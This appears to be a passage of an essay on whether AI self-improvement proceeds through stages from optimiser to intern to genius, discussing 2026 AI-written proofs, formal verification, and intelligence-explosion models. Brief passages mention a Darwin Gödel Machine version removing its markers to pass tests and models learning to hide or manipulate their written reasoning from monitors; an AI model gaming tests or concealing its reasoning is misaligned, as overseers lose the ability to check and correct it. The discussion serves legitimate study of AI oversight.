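The proof's length may have little to do with how hard its ideas are. Alpöge said he bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), soon divided the argument into 14 components and summarised it in three steps. The first uses number theory to find an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, the second uses analysis and that bound to rule out zeros on one side of the line, and the third uses a symmetry to rule them out on the other.

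By 2 December, Holtz (2026) had given a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on other people's simplification and exposition of the proof. The derivation omits one bound that the proof needs, and much of the difficulty may lie there. Even so, mathematicians could follow the outline of the argument within two weeks.

### Badly explained

In August 2026, Alpöge and Claude settled a question about the six-dimensional sphere that had been open since 1947. They showed that one can divide the sphere into pieces and label each point with three complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where the pieces meet. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the paper was nearly 100 pages long, and that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to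 take the time to explain the result clearly.

Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument, and did enough of the computations to convince himself that it was right. A program can be unclear in the same way. If every variable has a meaningless name, an engineer may need a week to work out what the code does, but after that anyone can read the engineer's notes.

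### Hard to find but possible to follow

The invariant subspace problem is about rules that move the points of a space. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the rule maps into itself. For example, a rotation of ordinary space about a vertical axis has two: the axis, which stays where it is, and the horizontal plane through the centre, which turns within itself. The problem is whether every well-behaved rule (a bounded linear operator) has an invariant subspace in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space.

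Experts had tried to solve the problem for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that in the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found rules without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, which are more general and need not have angles. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that every rule in Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but they withdrew their paper after someone found a gap. Enflo announced the same answer in 2023.

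On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that proves the opposite. Claude started with rules on finite-dimensional spaces that send every point to zero when applied enough times. It extended these rules to larger and larger spaces, joining copies of the same block with small disturbances, so that the rules approach a limit. Claude then assumed that the limiting rule has an invariant subspace and derived a contradiction. Part of the idea came from an OpenAI result on an easier problem, which Claude read on 5 November. An internal Claude model had the proof nine days later.

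Anthropic's researchers read the argument and confirmed it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation, as Go Check Yourself notes in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The proof is superhuman in the sense that no person had found it, but specialists can read it in full. Like the matrix multiplication result, it belongs to the genius stage.

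### A design that nobody has fully explained

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a slow electrical signal from one ten times as fast, using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Thompson's program began with random circuits, tested each on the real chip, and combined and altered the best ones. After several thousand generations, it produced a circuit that could distinguish the two signals.

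Fewer than half of the cells affected the circuit's performance. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through physical side effects that engineers normally try to prevent, such as small changes in the power supply. The circuit also worked worse on another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within a narrow range of temperatures. Thompson and a colleague later explained some, but not all, of its behaviour.

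Thompson's circuit comes closer to the last stage than any of the proofs does. A diagram of its 100 cells fits on one page, so length was not the obstacle, and Thompson could examine the finished circuit. But a few years without a full explanation do not prove that nobody could ever find one, and few people had any reason to keep trying. Failed attempts cannot prove that a design is beyond human understanding, though one good explanation would disprove it.

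The circuit was produced by a simple optimiser with a fixed score, so a process without intelligence can produce a design that is very hard to understand. Large language models are a more important example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", because training mostly repeats one simple step a vast number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully explain how the model works. They can read every line of the training code and still not know why the weights it produces give a particular answer.

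### Predicting a more intelligent agent

The best-known argument for expecting such a stage comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who argued in 1993 that people cannot foresee events beyond the point at which machines become more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky later explained the idea with chess. A beginner can't predict every move a grandmaster will make, because a beginner who could would be able to play those moves and be just as good. The beginner can still predict that the grandmaster will win, because the grandmaster is trying to win and is much better at chess.

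This argument is sound, but it is about prediction, while the last stage is about explanation. Nobody could have predicted the five pages that settled the invariant subspace problem, but specialists understood them once they had them. Conversely, someone with an exact copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them.

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) makes the stronger claim that the whole point of a self-improving AI is to think thoughts "categorically unavailable to us", and infers that unpredictability is essential to superintelligence. But a person may still be able to follow a thought that no person would have had. Vinge's argument supports a stage at which AI regularly surprises the best human programmers, but the genius stage already includes such surprises.

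Predicting success also depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do. In chess, the rules define the goal. When an engineer asks an AI for a better program, the AI may instead aim to pass the engineer's tests, as the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its markers did. People who can't follow the program then need another way to check whether it does what they want.

### Trusting a program without understanding it

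Engineers usually check such a program by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with the right answers, which takes no knowledge of how it works. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Tests also cover only the conditions in which people run them. Thompson's circuit passed its tests at room temperature and failed when the temperature changed too much.

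A proof can cover every input. Someone first writes a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker can be small and simple because it doesn't have to find the proof. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter, so people can accept one from an AI they neither understand nor trust.

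In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could not establish this. The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. Thompson's circuit relied on effects that the chip's logic diagram leaves out, so nobody could have proved from the diagram that it would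 work.

### Whether the specification is right

A proof is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules out that program, but still allows one that takes a year to sort a hundred names.

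The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Torres reports, posed four questions that people should ask about any AI-written proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step?

Software can do most of the compiling, matching the proof to its formal statement and looking for bugs in the kernel, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because Lean's main mathematical library already contained a statement of it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. People had to trust a short definition and the checkers rather than the code's 17 million lines.

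The invariant subspace proof needed more care. If its Lean statement had been about Banach spaces, the checker would have accepted a valid proof of a result known since the 1980s. Go Check Yourself checked the definitions, confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert space, and ran the proof through three separate checkers. It also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which means that it contains the limits of its sequences. The theorem is false without this requirement, and the checker rejected the altered version.

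The most important product of a self-improving AI is a better AI, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification of one. A developer can prove that the training code never crashes, but not that the trained model will be honest or good at research. Developers therefore have to rely on tests and on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this written reasoning less and less. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs. Developers often have to supervise those messages, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

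### Code and papers that people do not understand

Current evidence about ordinary code does not suggest that AI is heading towards programs that no human can follow. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. In mid-2026 Claude's code was still harder to read than people's, but the gap was closing fast as Claude became more capable, and the company expected Claude's code to be better than its engineers' within a year. This evidence is mostly staff opinion, and it concerns code that Claude writes for colleagues to read. An AI that writes only for other AIs would have less reason to keep its code readable.

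Anthropic's more immediate problem is that each engineer now merges eight times as much code. If reviewing a day's code used to take one hour, reviewing it with the same care would now take eight. Engineers therefore have to read less carefully or leave more of the review to AI. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A company can lose its understanding of its own software this way even if any competent engineer could follow each line.

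Researchers face the same risk with papers. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Their experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions, publish submissions under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

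A separate group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. These proposals make sense only if people can understand the work with effort. They address authors who have not learned what their own papers mean, which is a much more ordinary problem than a proof that nobody could understand.

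### Whether AI can explain its own work

An AI that can invent a method may also be able to teach it. In 2026, Claude wrote a paper on the Riemann zeta function, revised it for clarity, and wrote an account of how it had reached the result. Anthropic published the account along with transcripts of the process. An AI tutor can also answer as many questions as a reader has about a difficult paper, which its author rarely does.

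People can do much of the explaining themselves. *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) discusses an AI-assisted solution to a problem about shifted copies of a function. The four human authors of that solution wrote the final arguments by hand, added a readable overview and ran independent numerical checks. The result is understandable partly because they made this effort, which a company racing to train its next model may not do.

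An explanation can also be clear and wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They found that the machine-checked Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader could therefore understand every step of the written proof without learning why the Lean proof works.

An experiment can expose a false explanation of why a program works. Suppose an AI says that its new training method works because it shows the model easy examples before hard ones. Engineers can shuffle the examples and train again. If the model turns out just as good, the explanation is wrong.

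The harder case is a design that has no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a win. Anyone can check each move against the computer's table, but strong players can't find a plan behind most of them. There may be no plan, only a very large number of positions in which one move happens to work and the others don't. If some of the best programs are like this, even a more intelligent AI could not make them understandable.

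## Whether the stages come in this order

The claim that the stages come in this order can be read strictly or loosely. Read strictly, it means that a system completes each stage before it starts the next, so an AI that programs like a genius can also do everything an intern does. Read loosely, it means only that the first AI to do an intern's work appears before the first to do a genius programmer's work.

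### The case for the order

Inventing new methods seems to require the skills to implement and test them. Suppose a system thinks of a training method that needs a tenth of the usual data. To find out whether the method works, the system has to write the code, run the training, notice if a run fails for an unrelated reason, and compare the results fairly. These are intern tasks, and a system that couldn't do them couldn't tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

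Human careers follow the same order, in that people start as juniors, learn what tends to go wrong, and only later decide what others should work on. Research taste may depend on this experience, because someone who has fixed many broken experiments knows which results to distrust.

But whoever has an idea doesn't have to carry it out. Theoretical physicists leave most experiments to other people, and an AI with good ideas could leave the coding to engineers or to another AI. Careers also depend on trust, not just ability. A company gives new employees small tasks partly because it doesn't yet know how good they are. If AI companies hand over small tasks first for the same reason, their systems will seem to go through the stages in order regardless of their abilities.

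The dates don't fit even the loose reading well. EURISKO designed a fleet that beat every human entrant in 1981, and Thompson evolved his circuit, which is still only partly explained, in the mid-1990s. OpenAI announced its research intern only in September 2026. A defender of the order can reply that EURISKO and Thompson's program were optimisers, and that one strange design doesn't put a system at the last stage. That is fair, but it makes an impressive design poor evidence of which stage its maker has reached.

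### One system at several stages

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. He doubted, for example, that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. If Chollet was right, an AI's progress can't be measured on a single scale of intelligence.

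Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those in worlds where the past is no guide to the future. We don't live in such a world, and in ours some methods are more general than others.

Yudkowsky's example is a coin that may be biased. One program always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives the probability of heads as

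(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives 1/2 before any flips and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the second program does almost as well as the first after a couple of hundred flips. If it lands heads only 7% of the time, only the second program learns this. A person is more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails alternated, whereas Laplace's rule would stay close to 50%.

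This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence does not exist, but it doesn't establish that AI systems will go through the stages in order. Each predictor in Yudkowsky's example can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more. Real systems may not form such a sequence. If one model is better at proofs and another at server software, neither is more general than the other.

Such mismatches occurred in 2026. That autumn, OpenAI's AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, but its agents failed at three-quarters of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, Udinmwen reports. OpenAI may have used different models for the two kinds of work, and there is no human success rate to compare with the agents' result. The model behind Claude Fable 5.2 is better evidence because the comparison is within a single model. It solved two open problems about black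 holes, yet it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks that people had chosen and would check. Read strictly, the order claim is therefore false for this model, which did genius-stage work without completing the intern stage.

AI systems are also far more general now than Chollet's 2017 examples, which could only play Go or sort images into categories. A single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems, though its abilities are still very uneven.

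The history of self-improvement does not closely follow the proposed order either. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists the parts of an AI system that learning can change. For a long time a system adjusted only its weights, while people chose the data and objective and wrote the code. Later models also created their own practice tasks and scored their own answers. In late 2025, Weston and Foerster considered AI that rewrites its own code to be still in its infancy.

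In the proposed order, an AI improves code first and chooses its own problems much later. But some models were already setting themselves practice tasks before they were reliable interns. This is only a crude version of choosing problems, because inventing exercises takes much less judgement than deciding which research problem matters.

### What a job title implies

Human skills tend to occur together, so an employer who hires a brilliant programmer can usually assume they will also remember yesterday's meeting and notice if someone has switched off the tests.

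Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains a possible explanation. Suppose an ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If people inherit the genes independently, about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species like ours, and people share the same set with only slight differences. AI systems don't have this inheritance, so calling one an "intern" or a "genius" implies much less about its other skills than it would for a person. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2002 that there was no reason to expect an AI to have a human balance of abilities.

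Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people learn as they act, whereas AI developers usually separate learning from action. Job titles also obscure this difference, because they suggest that a junior becomes a senior by doing the job. A student who spends the summer repairing training runs is a better researcher by September, while an AI agent that does the same work may have some useful notes but still has the same weights.

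Developers can use records of the agent's work to train its successor, and can combine the experience of many agents. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where one development team can learn from millions of miles driven by a fleet. The next model may then improve at many kinds of work at once, or only at those with good records, and neither pattern is much like a human career.

The names of the stages are still a convenient way to describe the work left to people. When a company calls its AI an intern, it means that its staff must supply the questions and check the answers.

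### A sense for code

An AI with the built-in sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed in 2002 could become a brilliant programmer before it became a competent assistant. His argument starts from human vision. People recognise a face without reasoning about it, because the brain turns light into edges, shapes and objects before conscious thought begins. Yudkowsky calls such a system a sensory modality. People have none for code, so they must reason deliberately to work out what a program does.

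A programmer may have to follow a variable through forty lines of code to discover that it can be zero when the program divides by it. An AI with a sense for code might notice the mistake as easily as a person notices a crooked picture.

In an AI, this sense would cover its programming language, the machine code of its hardware and even a simplified language for teaching it basic concepts. The AI could also design whole programs as quickly and tirelessly as a compiler translates code, so it might outdo human programmers even if it had less general intelligence.

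Yudkowsky wrote that without significant intelligence, an AI would never be more than an optimising compiler. By his argument, the optimiser stage still comes first, but the genius programmer stage could come before the intern stage.

Later events fit his conclusion better than his reasoning. AI became very good at programming while still unreliable at much else. But language models learn programming languages from examples, much as they learn French, rather than through a sense for code built in by developers. Much of their skill probably comes from the vast amount of code available and from tests that can check the results automatically.

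Training may have given the models something like a sense for code. Such a sense should help with every kind of programming, so the models' many failures on code for running finished models are some evidence against it. This evidence is not strong, because even a programmer who reads code effortlessly can fail to fit a change into a large system.

### Many systems and people together

The ladder describes a single AI that moves from stage to stage. Drexler argues that AI can speed up its own development without any such system:

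1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

On this view, improvement happens across the whole collection of tools, models and people that produces new AI. One tool might search for better network designs while another monitors training runs and a third writes tests. Drexler calls these tools services, and one of the services is developing new services. The argument doesn't depend on the order in which companies automate the work.

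By 2017, researchers had programs that discovered better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network's weights. No AI could yet do an intern's job. The programs that discovered rules were optimisers, even though inventing such a rule sounds like work for a genius, because people had defined the set of possible rules for them to search. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

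The first step of Drexler's argument assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute, so the argument is better at describing how full automation might happen than at showing that it will. In 2019, Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combinations of more specialised systems, but one general large language model now provides many services by itself. This makes it somewhat more natural to speak of a single AI at a particular stage, although new models still come out of a development process that involves many tools and people, as Drexler described.

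*From AGI to ASI* considers how groups of human-level AI agents, such as fully automated corporations, could solve problems that no single member could. Dividing labour could also lead to further improvement, because specialisation saves resources that the group can use to add agents and specialise further. The paper compares this to Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food. If groups of less capable agents can also outperform their individual members, a group of interns might produce the work of a genius, and it would be unclear which stage "the AI" had reached.

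It is doubtful that interns working together can match a genius in this way. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. The MIRI reply uses this game to argue that human groups combine their abilities inefficiently, probably because speech is a slow way to share ideas. AI agents can exchange information much faster, so the game is weaker evidence about them.

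AI groups have a different weakness, which is that their members are often copies of one model with different instructions. *From AGI to ASI* attributes many of these groups' gains to working in parallel rather than to real specialisation. The earlier trial with 30 agents from one model family suggests that similar agents often fail at the same tasks.

Chollet took the relevant group to be all of civilisation. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in things like books, computers and science, so no single AI could do what billions of people did together over thousands of years. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise without outside help. One system can evidently overtake a civilisation at a task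 with a fixed way of scoring results, but much of AI research has none.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, want to keep people involved by building AI that works with human researchers at every step, including finding problems, designing experiments and writing up results. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should make faster progress. Developers could create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, as they have done for coding.

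Under this plan, an AI would help choose problems long before it could run a project alone. The network algorithm of Khanna, Putterman and Song showed that the AI would not always be the junior partner.

Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself, but their paper reports no experiment comparing the two. They also expect successful collaboration to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, so their view differs from the ladder mainly in how AI would reach that point.

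### Ranking systems by their share of the work

The best reply to all these objections is to drop the job titles and rank systems by the share of research steps they can do unaided. Yudkowsky's scale of who drives progress was an early version of this. The measure works for systems with uneven abilities, because any mixture of abilities gives some share, and it can also be applied to a group of systems. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 is similar, though it allows for human supervision.

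The result depends on how one counts the steps. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, divided as follows among the six phases that OpenAI uses to sort its agents' work, and two AI systems can each do some of the phases:

| Phase | Hours | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 5 | No | Yes |
| Design | 15 | No | Yes |
| Build | 35 | Yes | No |
| Run | 20 | Yes | No |
| Analyse | 20 | No | No |
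| Communicate | 5 | No | Yes |
| Share of hours | | 55% | 25% |
| Share of phases | | 33% | 50% |

System A is ahead if we count hours, and System B is ahead if we count phases. Neither count reflects that a bad decision in the first five hours can waste the other 95.

The steps also depend on one another. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If System A takes over its 55 hours, deciding goes from 5% to 11% of the human work. The list of steps can change too, since people now have to spend time checking AI's work.

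Restated this way, the ladder still runs from people doing nearly everything to AI doing nearly everything, and it gives a rough idea of how much work is left. But it no longer predicts which abilities come first, because any share that rises gradually from zero to 100% has to pass through 50%, whatever order the abilities arrive in. The top two stages also disappear, because a system that does every step as well as an average researcher and one whose designs no human can follow both score 100%.

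In a narrower version of the original prediction, AI may learn to do assigned work within a field before it learns to choose good problems. This fits mathematics, where models have solved problems that people selected, and AI research, where high-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce. However, agents may do little planning partly because researchers seldom ask them to. The narrower version would also split the genius stage in two, because AI would invent methods well before it developed research taste.

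## Whether each stage gives enough power to reach the next

The propulsion claim is that AI can get from each stage to the next without new human ideas. History is evidence against this claim for the first step, from optimiser to intern. Optimisers have existed for decades, and none has turned itself into an intern. People reached the intern stage by inventing language models and training them on human writing.

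The later steps are harder to judge because an AI that can run experiments and write training code is much better able to improve AI than a compiler was.

### The ladder question

In 2002 Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. He asked whether an AI at one stage can see enough improvements to reach the next. That depends less on the size of any one improvement than on how many others it triggers, and how many those trigger in turn.

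Suppose each gain lets the AI find further gains worth a fixed share, *m*, of the one before. The total is then the original gain multiplied by

1 + *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + *m*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, the AI ends up with twice the original gain, and if *m* is 0.9, with ten times. If *m* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. For the compiler that compiles itself, *m* was about 0.15. An AI could improve itself many times and still not reach the next stage. Small differences in *m* matter a great deal when it is close to 1, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

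Yudkowsky distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong self-improvement, in which the gains also make the improver better. Natural selection and human culture are both weak in this sense; natural selection produced cleverer apes without itself improving. Yudkowsky concluded that the steady growth of human knowledge is a poor guide to how fast a self-improving AI would advance. The AI would start with little ability, so its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

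At AI companies today, a model's weights stay fixed between training runs while it adds to the company's code, tools and notes, much as people add to their culture. When the company uses that work to train a better successor, the system making the improvements also becomes more capable.

This helps more when the AI has done more of the work on its successor. Yudkowsky pointed out that once an AI has improved a part of itself, any rise in its general ability lets it return to that part and improve it again. If it has worked on only a few small parts, improving them again adds little to what the programmers achieve. He did not claim to know when self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast it would then go.

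### The bootstrap fallacy

By the time Yudkowsky wrote, AI researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century, and every attempt had stalled. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports that many in the field concluded that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. People cited AM and EURISKO most often as examples because these programs had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

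There was also a theoretical argument. Every learning system has to make assumptions about what it will find. A program that assumes all relationships are straight lines can learn one from two measurements, but it will never learn a curve. A program with weaker assumptions could learn more kinds of relationship, but more slowly. So it seems that any system that learns fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

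Hall thought this was true of individuals but not of communities. One scientist may hold on to a wrong assumption for life, but others start from different assumptions, and science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. If people can build an AI equal to a human scientist, they can also build a community of such AIs.

Hall also drew on a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as a car factory does. Von Neumann thought machines were limited to this only below a critical level of complexity, which he called the complexity barrier. Machines above it could build others at least as complex as themselves. Living cells are above the barrier, since they reproduce, and animals evolved from single cells.

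If intelligence has a similar barrier, it may lie between the intern and genius stages. Hall suggested that the average human mind might be just below it. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. IQ is a poor measure of systems as uneven as today's models, but the contrast is similar to that between a very fast intern and a genius.

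Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would start more slowly than some writers feared. Hall expected a delay partly because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI, and so predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That reason no longer holds, because programming was one of the first things language models did well.

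### An introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that the barrier for AI is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operations and work out what to change. They start from von Neumann's answer to a puzzle about machines that copy themselves. Such a machine seems to need a complete blueprint of itself, which would have to include a blueprint of the blueprint, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using one blueprint in two ways. It copies the blueprint without interpreting it, then follows the blueprint to build a new machine, which receives the copy.

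Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, shows that a program can obtain its own code and simulate it for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add a part that evaluates the result and a part that changes the code. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has this structure, and they find no evidence that current models have it. A language model that repeatedly revises its own answers tends to stop improving them after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse.

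Zhang and colleagues state the threshold as a conjecture, and accept that crossing it would not guarantee improvement. The threshold applies less clearly to a laboratory than to a single model. A model cannot inspect all its own weights, but the company keeps the weights, training code and test results on its computers. AI agents can read the code, change it, train a small model and see what happens. Evolution also improved animals for hundreds of millions of years without any model of the process. A lack of introspection may explain why models stall when they have only their own output to learn from, but it is a weaker reason to expect a whole research process to stall.

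### A model of software progress

Hall's best evidence was that science has needed more and more scientists to keep advancing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses the same problem. It notes that in fields from computer hardware to drug development, the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. AI can speed up its own progress only if it adds to the research workforce faster than the problems get harder.

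A model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 makes this comparison exact:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*<sup>1 − β</sup> · *L*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much a given computer can do with the best available software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The exponent λ measures how well extra researchers can share the work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's efforts.

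The feedback comes through *L*. Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Whether progress speeds up then depends on the returns parameter,

*r* = λ / β

This is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1, it slows down.

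Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.8, *r* is 1.25, and the second doubling requires 2<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.74 times as much work as the first. The workforce is twice as large by then, so the second doubling takes 0.87 years. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 1.25, *r* is 0.8, and the second doubling requires 2.38 times as much work. The doubled workforce takes 1.19 years to do it, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

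| Doublings | Efficiency compared with the start | Years if *r* = 1.25 | Years if *r* = 1 | Years if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.8 | 10 | 24.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |

When *r* is 1.25, the doubling times add up to no more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are, so the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. This is not a forecast, because under the equation the eleventh doubling would take three months, about as long as it now takes to train one leading model, and the 43rd would take about a day.

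Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10<sup>13</sup>, or 43 doublings, before software reached its limits. Progress could become much harder well before that point, which would push *r* below 1. *From AGI to ASI* likewise expects such growth to slow long before it becomes infinite.

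AI can keep improving when *r* is below 1. In the example, it still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 25 years, which might be enough to reach the next stage. Automation would also greatly increase the supply of labour at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI can do research at expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If the workforce grew 1,000-fold and λ were 0.4, progress would at first be about 16 times as fast.

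The equation applies only once AI does all the research, so it is mainly relevant to progress from the genius stage onwards. It also treats better software as more workers, but a thousand copies of an intern-level AI may never have the idea needed to reach the genius level, however much work they do.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency rose in the past with how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency every ten, *r* would be 1.2. But effort is hard to count, and if it had doubled every nine months instead, *r* would be 0.9, which would reverse the conclusion.

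According to Davidson and colleagues, Epoch AI's estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a value of about 1.25 from the same line of work, which covers fields such as computer vision and computer chess. These fields are convenient because people have measured progress in them for a long time, but a chess program is not much like a large language model.

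Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) argues from such data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted the estimates to include kinds of progress besides efficiency, and got 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before at 0.4, and 39% less time at 3.6.

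The two papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, as the companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges, so they are not independent evidence. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at only about 50%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also calls the evidence inconclusive, but says acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for.

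Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

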